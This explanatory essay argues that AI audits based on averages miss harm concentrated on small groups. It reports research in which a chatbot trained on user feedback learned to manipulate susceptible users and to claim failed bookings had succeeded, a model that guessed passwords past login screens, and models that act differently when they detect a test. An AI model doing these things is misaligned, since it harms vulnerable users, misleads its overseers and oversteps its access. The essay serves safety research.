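# Why audits based on averages miss harm that optimizing systems concentrate on small groups

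## What an average reveals about a system and what it leaves out

An audit of an AI system tests whether the system's behavior meets certain criteria. Many audits report a single number, such as the share of a chatbot's responses that were unsafe. An *aggregate audit* reports an average over all cases, or averages over a few broad groups. It can pass a system that treats nearly everyone well and a few people very badly, because a small number of bad outcomes barely changes an average, even when they all fall on the same people. The problem is worst for an *optimizer*, meaning a training process, algorithm or firm that adjusts behavior to raise a measured reward or profit, because harming a small group may be what raises that reward or profit. Competition lawyers see a version of this problem in predatory pricing, where a dominant firm's average price can seem acceptable while its price to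 a few contested customers is low enough to drive out a rival.

### How an audit works

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur sort auditors by who employs them. An internal auditor works for the organization under audit. An external auditor is independent, but the organization hires it. A third-party auditor works for someone else, such as a regulator, and sometimes gets no cooperation from the organization. AI developers run many of their tests internally and publish the results in a "system card" when they release a model.

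Outside auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can choose the inputs and observe the outputs but cannot see how the system works. Cen and Alur consider it an advantage that such a test shows exactly how the system would behave in practice. That can only be true for the inputs the auditor tried, and with recent models it may not be true even for those. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, warns that flaws in a simulated test environment can reveal to the model that it is being tested and change its behavior.

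The same card describes a large behavioral audit that starts from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model acts out these scenarios with the model under test in about 4,100 sessions, and a judge model scores each transcript on several dozen dimensions, including deception of users and help with fraud. Anthropic averages the scores over all the sessions. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finances is also scored for harmful sexual content. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes many of the averages hard to interpret in absolute terms, and uses them mainly to compare models.

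The main safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations based on production data, chosen because existing models were not yet handling them well. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

Unlike these two tests, *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has a fixed pass mark. It assigns one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", based on the percentage of a system's responses that violate the benchmark's standards. An "Excellent" system gives violating responses at most 0.1% of the time, while the lower grades depend on how the system compares with a reference system. The top-level grade pools responses across all hazard categories, and each hazard also gets its own grade. However,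 the hazard categories sort requests by topic, not by kind of user.

### Prevalence times harm rate

A *subgroup* is any set of people or situations with shared features, whether or not anyone has named it in advance. Requests in Hindi and users who have recently lost a parent are both subgroups. The *prevalence* of a subgroup is its share of all cases. The *harm rate* is the share of cases, overall or within a subgroup, in which the system causes harm.

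Suppose an auditor divides all cases into $k$ subgroups that do not overlap and together cover everything. Write $p_i$ for the prevalence of subgroup $i$ and $h_i$ for its harm rate. The overall harm rate $H$ is then

$$H = p_1h_1 + p_2h_2 + \dots + p_kh_k.$$

Out of $N$ cases, $p_iN$ fall in subgroup $i$, and the system does harm in $h_ip_iN$ of those. Adding up the harmful cases across subgroups and dividing by $N$ gives the average harm rate, $\sum_i p_ih_i$. The subgroups must not overlap, because otherwise some cases count twice. For example, an auditor interested in both women and people over 60 has to split the cases into four groups by sex and age before adding.

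Suppose a system harms a 2% subgroup half the time and never harms anyone else. Its overall harm rate is $0.02 \times 0.5 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.01$, or 1%. A system that harms everyone 1% of the time has the same overall rate, so auditors who look only at that rate cannot tell the two systems apart.

Two systems with the same average rate of harm can affect their users differently. If 1,000 people use each system ten times, each system handles 10,000 cases, and about 100 of them are harmful. When every use carries an independent 1% risk of harm, about 96 people are harmed, nearly all of them once. The system that concentrates harm affects only 20 people, about five times each, and the other 980 are not harmed.

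An average does still put a ceiling on how badly a system can treat a subgroup. No term in the sum is negative, so $p_ih_i$ cannot exceed $H$, and therefore $h_i \le H/p_i$. The ceiling is tight for large subgroups and useless for small ones:

| Prevalence of the subgroup | Highest possible harm rate if the overall rate is 1% | Highest possible harm rate if the overall rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
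| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The last column corresponds to the "Excellent" threshold in *AILuminate*. A system could reach that grade and still fail every request of one kind, if that kind made up no more than one in a thousand test cases.

Claude Fable 5.1 gives a milder example from practice. Anthropic tested the model with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reported the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm. The overall figure was 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% on the consumer site claude.ai, where standing instructions add safety guidance. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, had scored 96.34% without such instructions. Anthropic traces most of the drop of 1.67 percentage points to one area, illegal substances, though the overall figures alone would suggest a slight general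 decline. If the 16 areas had equal numbers of prompts and illegal substances accounted for just over half of the drop, the rate in that area would have fallen by about 13 points. It is debatable how much harm this reflects, since Anthropic grades the test strictly and many of the failing responses actively discouraged drug use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports an overall rate slightly below that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

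### Three ways past an audit

Dilution occurs when the test includes the subgroup and the judge recognizes the harm, but the average harm is still low enough to pass, as in the 2% example. The information is in the data, but the auditor loses it by averaging all the results together.

The remedy is to report a separate harm rate for each subgroup, and the main difficulty is choosing the subgroups. Antitrust courts and economists have tried restricting a price-cost test (a comparison of a dominant firm's price with some measure of its cost) to the sales that a rival could have won. Computer scientists have built audits that check a very large family of subgroups fixed in advance. Both approaches need enough cases from a small group to measure harm to it, and regulators sometimes don't require the measurement when there are too few. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring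 tools that compares each demographic category's selection rate with that of the most favored category. According to the National Law Review, the final rules let the auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and publish the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can still calculate the missing ratio.

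An audit can miss harm to a subgroup because the test contains none of its members. The audit measures $q_1h_1 + \dots + q_kh_k$, where $q_i$ is subgroup $i$'s share of the *test* cases and $h_i$ is its harm rate. This sum equals the true harm rate only if the test mirrors actual use. If $q_i$ is zero, the harm rate in that subgroup has no effect on the score. Anthropic tested harmful requests in seven languages, so the result provides no direct evidence about other languages. Most sessions of its behavioral audit are in English, and the company notes that its averages therefore underweight bad behavior that appears more readily in other languages.

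Test designers cannot list everything that belongs in the sample. Raman, Shen and colleagues point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that companies providing general-purpose models often do not know in advance what people will use them for. By choosing difficult conversations, OpenAI gives extra weight to known weaknesses, which is useful but helps less with a group whose problems nobody has recorded.

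Reanalyzing the existing test data won't fix this. The auditor needs new cases, either from a larger random sample of real use or from an active search for the group that the system treats worst. The search has limits too. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes some behaviors as too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioral testing.

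Some harm is visible only when cases are compared, even if the test includes the affected subgroup. A $60 quote for a train ticket looks unremarkable until one learns that the next customer was quoted $45 for the same seat at the same moment. A judge who examines one response at a time would score both quotes as harmless, so the measured harm $h_i$ would be zero for everyone, and even a perfect breakdown by subgroup would find nothing.

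Social scientists solved a form of this problem with matched pairs. Cen and Alur describe a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Any one rejection might have had an innocent explanation, but résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

The same idea applies to a machine's individual decisions. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method that scores each of a hiring system's decisions for bias, so that human reviewers can start with the worst. The 5% of decisions with the highest scores contained 55% of the candidates whom the system had harmed. When reviewers chose the same number of decisions by group membership instead, they found 6% of the harmed candidates, no better than choosing at random. Knowing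 that a group fares worse on average evidently did little to help reviewers find the people who had been harmed.

The remedy is to compare outcomes between people who differ in one respect, or between one subgroup and the rest, before deciding whether harm has occurred, but this does not catch every harm. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that a personalized response may contain nothing that a standard audit would detect as harmful, and that users who share a demographic identity may still legitimately disagree about whether it harms them. Matching people by demographic group would miss that disagreement, so an auditor would have to ask the users.

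### Thin data and reward

The identity holds whatever causes the harm, but the cause affects where an auditor should look and what a developer should do next.

Some concentrated harm is accidental. Raman and colleagues cite models for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, that are more accurate on lighter skin because their training data overrepresent lighter-skinned patients. They also cite speech recognition systems that consistently do worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The developer of a melanoma detector gains nothing from its errors on dark skin. Fixing them would raise the detector's measured accuracy, if only slightly, and the obvious way to fix them is to add data from darker-skinned patients. An auditor can make a fair guess at where such weaknesses are by checking which groups are scarce in the training data.

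Optimization can produce the same uneven pattern for a different reason, which is that harming one subgroup earns reward. *Targeting* here means behaving harmfully toward one subgroup and acceptably toward the rest, whether by design or as a result of training. In one experiment, a language model trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the 2% who were susceptible. A group's scarcity in the data is a poor guide to this kind of harm, and more data from the affected group may even help the optimizer identify its members more reliably.

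An auditor can distinguish accidental weakness from harm that the reward encourages by asking how the measured reward would change if the system treated the subgroup better. If the reward would rise, the weakness is probably an accident. If it would fall, training pushes the system toward treating the subgroup worse, and will keep doing so until someone changes the reward. Real cases can be mixed, such as when a small model can only improve on a rare group by getting worse on a common one.

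Anthropic found an instance of the second kind while training Mythos 5.1, though the subgroup was a situation rather than a set of people. In a small fraction of the training tasks, the model had to operate a computer that opened on a login screen, with no valid password in the instructions. Guessing common passwords earned reward. Anthropic then built a separate test around login screens, using environments that had not shown this fault in training. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess credentials in every task, and Mythos 5.1 went on to more serious circumvention in about 20% of attempts. Yet an automated classifier flagged credential misuse in only 0.43% of episodes over the whole reinforcement learning run, and it never flagged the model in a fixed set of older environments. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the classifier counts only clear-cut cases and the login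 test counts any guess. The problem was what the tasks rewarded, not a shortage of examples, and more tasks of the same kind would presumably have strengthened the habit. Anthropic changed the incentives by removing about half of its computer-use environments from future training runs until it could improve them, and by adding new ones that discourage such behavior.

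## Why optimizing under an average limit concentrates harm

Anthropic responded to the login-screen habit by changing what its training tasks rewarded. A developer who wants to keep the reward unchanged can instead limit average harm and let training maximize reward within that limit. This usually reduces total harm. However, the limit still allows some harm, and an optimizer tends to get the most reward by concentrating all of the allowed harm in the few cases where it increases reward the most.

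### Spending a harm budget

As before, $p_i$ is the prevalence of subgroup $i$ and $h_i$ is its harm rate. Let $g_i$ be the gain from harm in that subgroup, meaning the extra reward from a harmful case compared with a harmless one, and let $L$ be the limit on the overall harm rate. Assume for now that every gain is positive. The optimizer chooses harm rates between 0 and 1 to maximize

$$\sum_i p_ih_ig_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_ih_i \le L.$$

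Computer scientists call this the fractional knapsack problem. Someone filling a knapsack with gold dust and silver dust should pack all the gold first, then as much silver as fits. Here the limit on average harm is the size of the knapsack, and the subgroup with the highest gain is the gold.

Suppose a policy sometimes harms subgroup B and does not always harm subgroup A, even though harming A would gain more. Moving a small amount of harm $\varepsilon$ from B to A, so that $p_Bh_B$ falls by $\varepsilon$ and $p_Ah_A$ rises by $\varepsilon$, keeps average harm the same but raises the reward by $\varepsilon(g_A - g_B)$. The original policy was therefore not the best one. The best policy harms every case in the subgroup with the highest gain, then every case in the next, until the budget runs out. If no two gains are equal, at most one subgroup, the one where the budget runs out, has a harm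 rate strictly between 0 and 1. If some harms are worse than others, the same argument applies with subgroups ranked by gain per unit of harm.

For example, suppose a system has 1,000 users who all use it equally often, and its average rate of harm can't exceed 2%. The system earns 5 units of reward for each user it harms at every opportunity in a group of 20, and 1 unit for each of the other 980. Harming everyone 2% of the time earns 0.02 × 20 × 5 = 2 units from the small group and 0.02 × 980 × 1 = 19.6 from the large one, or 21.6 in total. Harming only the 20 users, at every opportunity, also averages 2% but earns 100.

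| Policy | Harm rate among the 20 | Harm rate among the 980 | Overall harm rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,080 |
| Best policy under a 3% limit | 100% | 1.02% | 3% | 110 |
| Best policy under a 2% limit | 100% | 0% | 2% | 100 |
| Harm spread evenly under a 2% limit | 2% | 2% | 2% | 21.6 |
| Best policy under a 1% limit | 50% | 0% | 1% | 50 |

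Compared with no limit, the 2% limit completely protects 980 users and does nothing for the other 20. Those 20 make up 2% of the users, so the optimizer harms them less only if the limit is below 2%.

A developer could get the same result by dropping the limit and subtracting a fixed penalty from the optimizer's score for each unit of harm. Causing harm then raises the score wherever the gain per unit of harm exceeds the penalty. For instance, a penalty of 3 reproduces the best policy under the 2% limit.

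### When harm spreads out

Optimization favors concentrating harm only when harming some users yields more than harming others. If harming any user yielded 1, every way of using up the budget would yield 20, and the optimizer would not favor concentrating harm over spreading it. The limit would still permit concentration, so whether it occurred would depend on accidents of training.

Gains may also shrink as harm becomes more frequent, perhaps because users grow suspicious or leave. The best policy then tends to equalize the gain from one more harmful case across subgroups, which spreads the harm somewhat. If this gain falls linearly from its starting value (5 or 1) to zero when every case is harmful, the best policy under the 2% limit still harms the 20 in about 80% of their cases and everyone else in about 0.4%.

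An optimizer that cannot tell users apart has to treat them all alike, so it can earn only 21.6. But if it has even a crude clue, such as a feature that picks out 40 users, including all of the 20, it can harm those 40 half the time and earn 60. A language model receives everything a user writes to it, and that text may well contain such clues.

### Targeting without a limit

Targeting can also arise when there is no limit. Suppose harming one of the 980 now loses 1 unit of reward, perhaps because most users notice and leave bad ratings, while harming one of the 20 still earns 5. The optimizer will then harm only the 20. An example is the experiment with simulated users, in which a model learned to manipulate the susceptible 2%.

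The harm rates are exactly those of the best policy under a 2% limit, so even an auditor who measures both groups perfectly cannot tell whether harming any person improves the system's objective or only harming one of the 20 does. Loosening the limit from 2% to 3% would distinguish the two cases, because the system would start harming some of the 980 only if that also improved its objective.

### One price for every prompt

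Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model toward responses the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which adds a second learned score, the *cost*, to measure how harmful a response is. A cost above zero means the response is unsafe. Training maximizes average reward while keeping average cost below a limit, often zero. It also penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting behavior.

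Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the ideal solution to this problem. They use it to steer a finished model as it generates text, but the formula does not depend on that. The best policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

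where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. The number $\lambda$ is what Chittepu and colleagues call a "shadow price for harmfulness", and it is the same for every prompt. It plays the same role as the price of 3 in the example with 1,000 users: a response can be more harmful if it earns enough reward to pay for it.

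With the drift penalty, the best policy harms each group at an intermediate rate instead of always or never. Suppose the starting model harms both groups of users half the time, the gain per harmful case is 5 for the 20 users and 1 for the others, and the limit is again 2%. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy harms the 20 about 40% of the time and the others about 1.2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rates are about 88% and 0.25%. A strong drift penalty therefore makes harm less concentrated, at least when the starting model treats both groups alike.

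### Safety compensation

Cost scores like those of Safe RLHF can be negative, unlike costs in the knapsack model. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that very safe responses can therefore offset unsafe ones, which they called "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe.

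This differs from the concentration in the knapsack model. In effect, negative costs enlarge the budget, because each point of extra caution on one prompt allows a point of harm on another. Counting harm as yes or no would prevent this offsetting. The two answers would score 0 and 1, a harm rate of 50%, and extra caution in the first answer could not lower it. Harm could still be concentrated, as in the example with 1,000 users, which already counts harm as yes or no.

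Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem using Alpaca-7B, an open language model. They selected prompts on which the model's average harm score was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not meaningfully improve safety. This is expected because Safe RLHF reduces the penalty on harm whenever the average score is below the limit, which lets training favor helpfulness.

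The proposed remedy, rectified policy optimization, replaces each cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$ before averaging. Safe responses then count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. In the two-prompt example, the rectified costs are 0 and 5, the average is 2.5, and the model fails. Because rectified costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if every response is safe. During training, the method rewards safe responses for helpfulness alone and penalizes unsafe ones for their cost. The penalty for a given cost can increase as training proceeds but never decrease.

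The researchers then compared the method with Safe RLHF on test prompts that they had not selected in this way. The cost model used in training graded one set of responses, and GPT-4o graded another set, mostly to prompts from other sources:

| Starting model | Safety training | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
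| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Rectified | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Llama, Safe RLHF stayed well under the limit, yet 23% of its responses were unsafe, so the problem isn't confined to hand-picked prompts. The rectified method also scored higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness for both models. GPT-4o's lower figures suggest that the 96% is optimistic, since a model can learn to satisfy the cost model used to train it.

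In practice, the rectified method doesn't completely remove the allowance for unsafe responses. The proof requires that the penalty for a violation can grow without bound, but the researchers capped it at 15 for Alpaca, so the optimizer can still favor a slightly unsafe response if its reward is high enough. And if a developer tolerated any rectified average above zero, the optimizer could again concentrate all the allowed harm on one subgroup.

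In an earlier paper, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained versions of Llama 2 with different fixed penalty weights on harm. With a weight of 1, the average harm score was −9.47. With a weight of 0.4, it was −0.58, just under the limit of zero. They judged the second version the best because it earned more reward while still meeting the limit. Its harm scores had a spread of 16.70 around the average. If that figure is a standard deviation and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses were unsafe even though the average met the limit.

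### Which newer methods still limit an average

Some of the methods that researchers have proposed since then fix other weaknesses of Safe RLHF but still limit average cost. Suppose 4,000 test responses are split evenly between costs of −10 and 5, and the limit is zero. Applied to the same scores, the various rules give different verdicts:

| Rule | Quantity that must not exceed zero | Value | Verdict |
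|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | −2.5 | Pass |
| High-confidence constraint | Average cost plus a margin for sampling error (90% confidence) | −2.35 | Pass |
| Fixed penalty on the average | Amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit | 0 | Pass |
| Rectified policy optimization | Average cost after replacing negative costs with zero | 2.5 | Fail |
| Tail limit | Average cost of the worst 10% of responses | 5 | Fail |
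| Hard constraint | Highest cost of any response | 5 | Fail |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduced the high-confidence constraint to reduce the risk that a model passes a safety test by luck. The method trains a model against a pessimistic estimate of average cost, then tests it on prompts held back from training. If the upper confidence bound on average cost is above the limit, the method returns no model. In one run at each of five limits, it always produced a model that met the limit, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

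The confidence bound protects against sampling error, but it still limits only the average. The margin shrinks as the test grows, so with enough data the rule becomes almost the same as an ordinary average limit. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, but Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts rare in training may become more common.

The fixed penalty comes from *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025). It is much like the rectified penalty, but it takes the average before ignoring negative values, so the −10 can cancel the 5. Pandit and colleagues say they enforce safety on average rather than for each response because they expect a rule for each response to make training brittle. Their cost score runs only from 0 to 1, so a very safe answer cannot offset much. But with a limit of 0.1, nine responses that score 0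 still allow one that scores 1.

A hard constraint does not allow such trades. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeDPO* that earlier researchers replaced it with a limit on average cost to make the computation tractable. Their own method trains directly on pairs of responses that people have compared and labeled as safe or unsafe. It reverses the preference if people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and discards the pair if both responses are unsafe. They prove that the ideal solution never gives an unsafe response, provided the starting model has at least some minimum chance of answering each prompt safely.

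A trained model only approximates that ideal, and the labels may be wrong. Discarding pairs could also affect small groups. If both recorded answers to some rare kind of prompt are usually unsafe, most examples of that kind drop out of training, and the model has to learn to handle it from other prompts.

### Limits on the worst cases

A tail limit is a compromise between limiting the average and forbidding every violation. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that causes no harm in 90 episodes and 100 units of harm in each of the other 10. Its average harm of 10 is well within a limit of 25, but its CVaR over the worst 10% is 100.

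Developers can apply tail measures to language models during or after training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximizes the average reward over the worst fraction of responses instead of over all of them. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents a method that keeps the CVaR of human-rated harm at a chosen level when the model generates responses. It needs less computation when automatic harm ratings agree more closely with human ones.

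*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's harm scores ("costs") with that of the model before safety training. With each model's scores sorted from lowest to highest, the new model "dominates" if its score is no higher at any point in the ranking. A developer can weight some parts of the ranking more than others. Equal weights essentially bring back a limit on the average, while putting all the weight on the highest scores gives a limit on CVaR.

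In their tests on a small Qwen model, 97% of responses were safe with CVaR weights, 93% with Safe RLHF, and 92% with equal weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, though its worst responses had lower costs, so an audit of average cost would have ranked Safe RLHF as safer. The CVaR version was also less helpful. The training rule adds up improvements across the ranking without subtracting any places where the new model is worse, so a large improvement among mild responses could hide a deterioration among the worst ones. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires such deteriorations to vanish, and report that they typically almost vanish by the end of training.

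Tail limits may be impossible to meet without giving up most of the reward. Tetteh and Fleming studied simulated machines that had to reach goals among hazards or run without exceeding a speed limit. On one hazard task, their own controller's safety penalty averaged 20, under the limit of 25, but it averaged 204 in the worst tenth of episodes. When they tried four families of stricter constraints on hazard tasks, the reward collapsed before the tail came within the limit. But on three of the four running tasks, their controller met the tail limit in every training run and still performed well. They suggest that a tail is controllable when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. This is plausible, but at least one method met the tail limit on each running task and none did on any hazard task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

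To detect harm concentrated on a small group, a tail limit also has to be measured over users rather than cases. In the example with 1,000 users, 2% of cases are harmful whether the optimizer spreads the harm evenly or concentrates it on 20 people. The worst 10% of *cases* include all the harmful ones under both policies, so CVaR over cases is 20% for both. When each case is counted as either harmful or not, this measure always equals the overall harm rate divided by 10%, up to a maximum of 100%. The auditor has to calculate each user's harm rate first and then average over the worst 10% of *users*, which gives 2% when the harm is spread evenly and 20% when it all falls on 20 people.

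## How training on user feedback singles out susceptible users

The knapsack model assumes that the optimizer starts with information about which users it can harm to score higher. A language model has to learn this from feedback during training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024; published at ICLR 2025) tested whether a chatbot would learn it through ordinary training with simulated users. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, the model learned to manipulate the 2% of users who were susceptible.

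### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

AI developers usually pay annotators to judge a model's responses. Ratings from users cost nothing, and a company has a commercial interest in pleasing its users. But users sometimes approve of responses that are bad for them. Williams and colleagues call a user *gameable* if a model can get positive feedback from that user by harmful means.

Their main experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Each round of further training has four steps:

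1. The model responds in a fresh batch of conversations, by default 160 per environment.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each response from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. The rest drop out.
4. A training algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes responses like the first set more likely and responses like the second set less likely.

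The updated model then starts the next round. KTO suits this data because it needs only good and bad examples, while standard RLHF needs paired comparisons. Training continues until the ratings stop rising. The researchers then evaluate the highest-rated version, since a developer would probably release that one.

### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers built four environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for them, and no training run used the same opening twice, so the model could not memorize what each user liked.

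| Environment | Situation | Openings | Behavior learned when every user was gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user is tempted to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | 76,800 | Encouraging the habit |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see | 12,800 | Claiming that the booking worked, or talking the user out of it |
| Action-advice | The user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time | 25,600 | Leaving out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
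| Political-questions | The user asks for an opinion and hints at their own | 12,800 | Agreeing strongly, however extreme the view |

When all the users were gameable, harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was considering selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

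Parts of the design rewarded harm unusually well. The booking tool always failed, and the model was told that users could not see the error messages. In action-advice, users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it, which tended to raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for a tool to fail constantly and for users to consistently enjoy harmful actions. They say their aim was to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does.

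### A model that harms 2% of its users

It is also unrealistic for everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot to want encouragement to drink or steal, so the researchers divided the therapy-talk users into gameable users and others. The two groups differed in two ways.

The first difference between gameable users and the others was in their feedback. When the topic was overspending, the simulated user was instructed to want the chatbot's approval of the spending if gameable, and advice against it if not. The second difference was in the background notes that came with each conversation, which stood in for a chatbot's memory of earlier sessions. The notes gave the user's age, job, history and character traits. Gameable users had traits suggesting that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and the others had traits suggesting independence.

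Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to respond appropriately to the rest. The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a user named Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. Both versions sent the same message asking for help with his anger. When the notes described Mateo as open to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his stress. When they described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, it told him to yell at his staff and family more often.

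The ratings show why targeting was the best strategy. In the table below, the first two columns of ratings come from the experiment, and the last column is their average, weighted 2% and 98%.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average rating with 2% gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
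| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A model that encouraged every user's bad habits would get very poor feedback if most users didn't reward it for doing so. It would get better feedback by targeting only the users who did, even without a limit on average harm.

The gameable users also accounted for only 0.04 points of the 0.39-point rise in the average rating. A developer watching user satisfaction would have correctly concluded that the product was getting better for nearly everyone.

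The model trained with 2% gameable users moved only about halfway toward the rating that gameable users gave the model trained only on them. Yet the researchers report that models harmed gameable users almost equally often, whatever share of users was gameable. Both findings can be true because every conversation that scored above the midpoint of the harm scale counted equally as harmful, no matter how far above it scored.

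The researchers conjecture that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share. They compare this to how a model can learn about Paris without Paris taking up 5% of its training data. If they are right, the problem gets worse as a service grows. A group that accounts for 0.1% of conversations supplies 10 examples out of 10,000 but 10,000 out of 10 million, which gives the model far more to learn from even though the group's weight in an average is the same.

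A direct test would hold the number of gameable examples fixed while changing their share. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) provides some indirect support, finding that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information. But those users were attackers who had designed their prompts to do this, and the false information reached everyone rather than a targeted group.

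### How clear the cues have to be

Notes that describe a user as gullible almost tell the model whom to manipulate. At the suggestion of reviewers, Williams and colleagues tried four other ways of distinguishing the two groups, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **Favorite color.** The notes showed that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the first group faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility.
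- **Obvious wording.** There were no notes, but the users' messages were fairly easy to tell apart. Learning was again faster.
- **Subtle wording.** The messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled after one message and did better after a second.
- **Identical openings.** Only the user's later replies could reveal the difference. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with others.

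So the model did not need to be told that a user was gullible. The researchers suspect that this information may even have slowed learning by making the model more careful with those users at first.

These checks are less reassuring for the 2% result than they look, because a weak cue is much less useful when gameable users are rare. The researchers themselves expect the error rates to depend on the mix of users. The ratings in the table above allow a rough calculation. Harmful encouragement gains about 4.31 points with a gameable user (8.61 − 4.30) and loses about 5.37 points with anyone else (6.79 − 1.42). It therefore raises the expected rating only if the probability that the user is gameable is above

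$$\frac{5.37}{5.37 + 4.31} \approx 55\%.$$

Suppose some cue appears in conversations with 75% of gameable users and 20% of others. If half of all users are gameable, then 79% of the people who show the cue are gameable, and harming them increases reward. If only 2% are gameable, that figure falls to 7%, and harming the people who show the cue no longer increases reward. At that share, the cue would have to be about 60 times as common among gameable users as among others for the harm to increase reward.

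Explicit notes about gullibility can easily be that informative, though a single message might not be. The researchers used the notes partly as a proxy for what a model could learn about someone over very long conversations, which is reasonable for a chatbot with a memory. The calculation is crude, since a model can also give mildly indulgent advice without losing much positive feedback from other users, but it suggests that rare groups are safer from targeting when a system knows less about each user.

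### Why the benchmarks missed it

The researchers ran three public benchmarks on their trained models. Two measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The first measures how much the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests that a particular answer is right or wrong. The second measures how far the model's feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution shifts when the user mentions liking it, disliking it or having written it. The third measures toxicity. The model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion. Lower scores are better on all three.

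| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback on work | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, gameable users only | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

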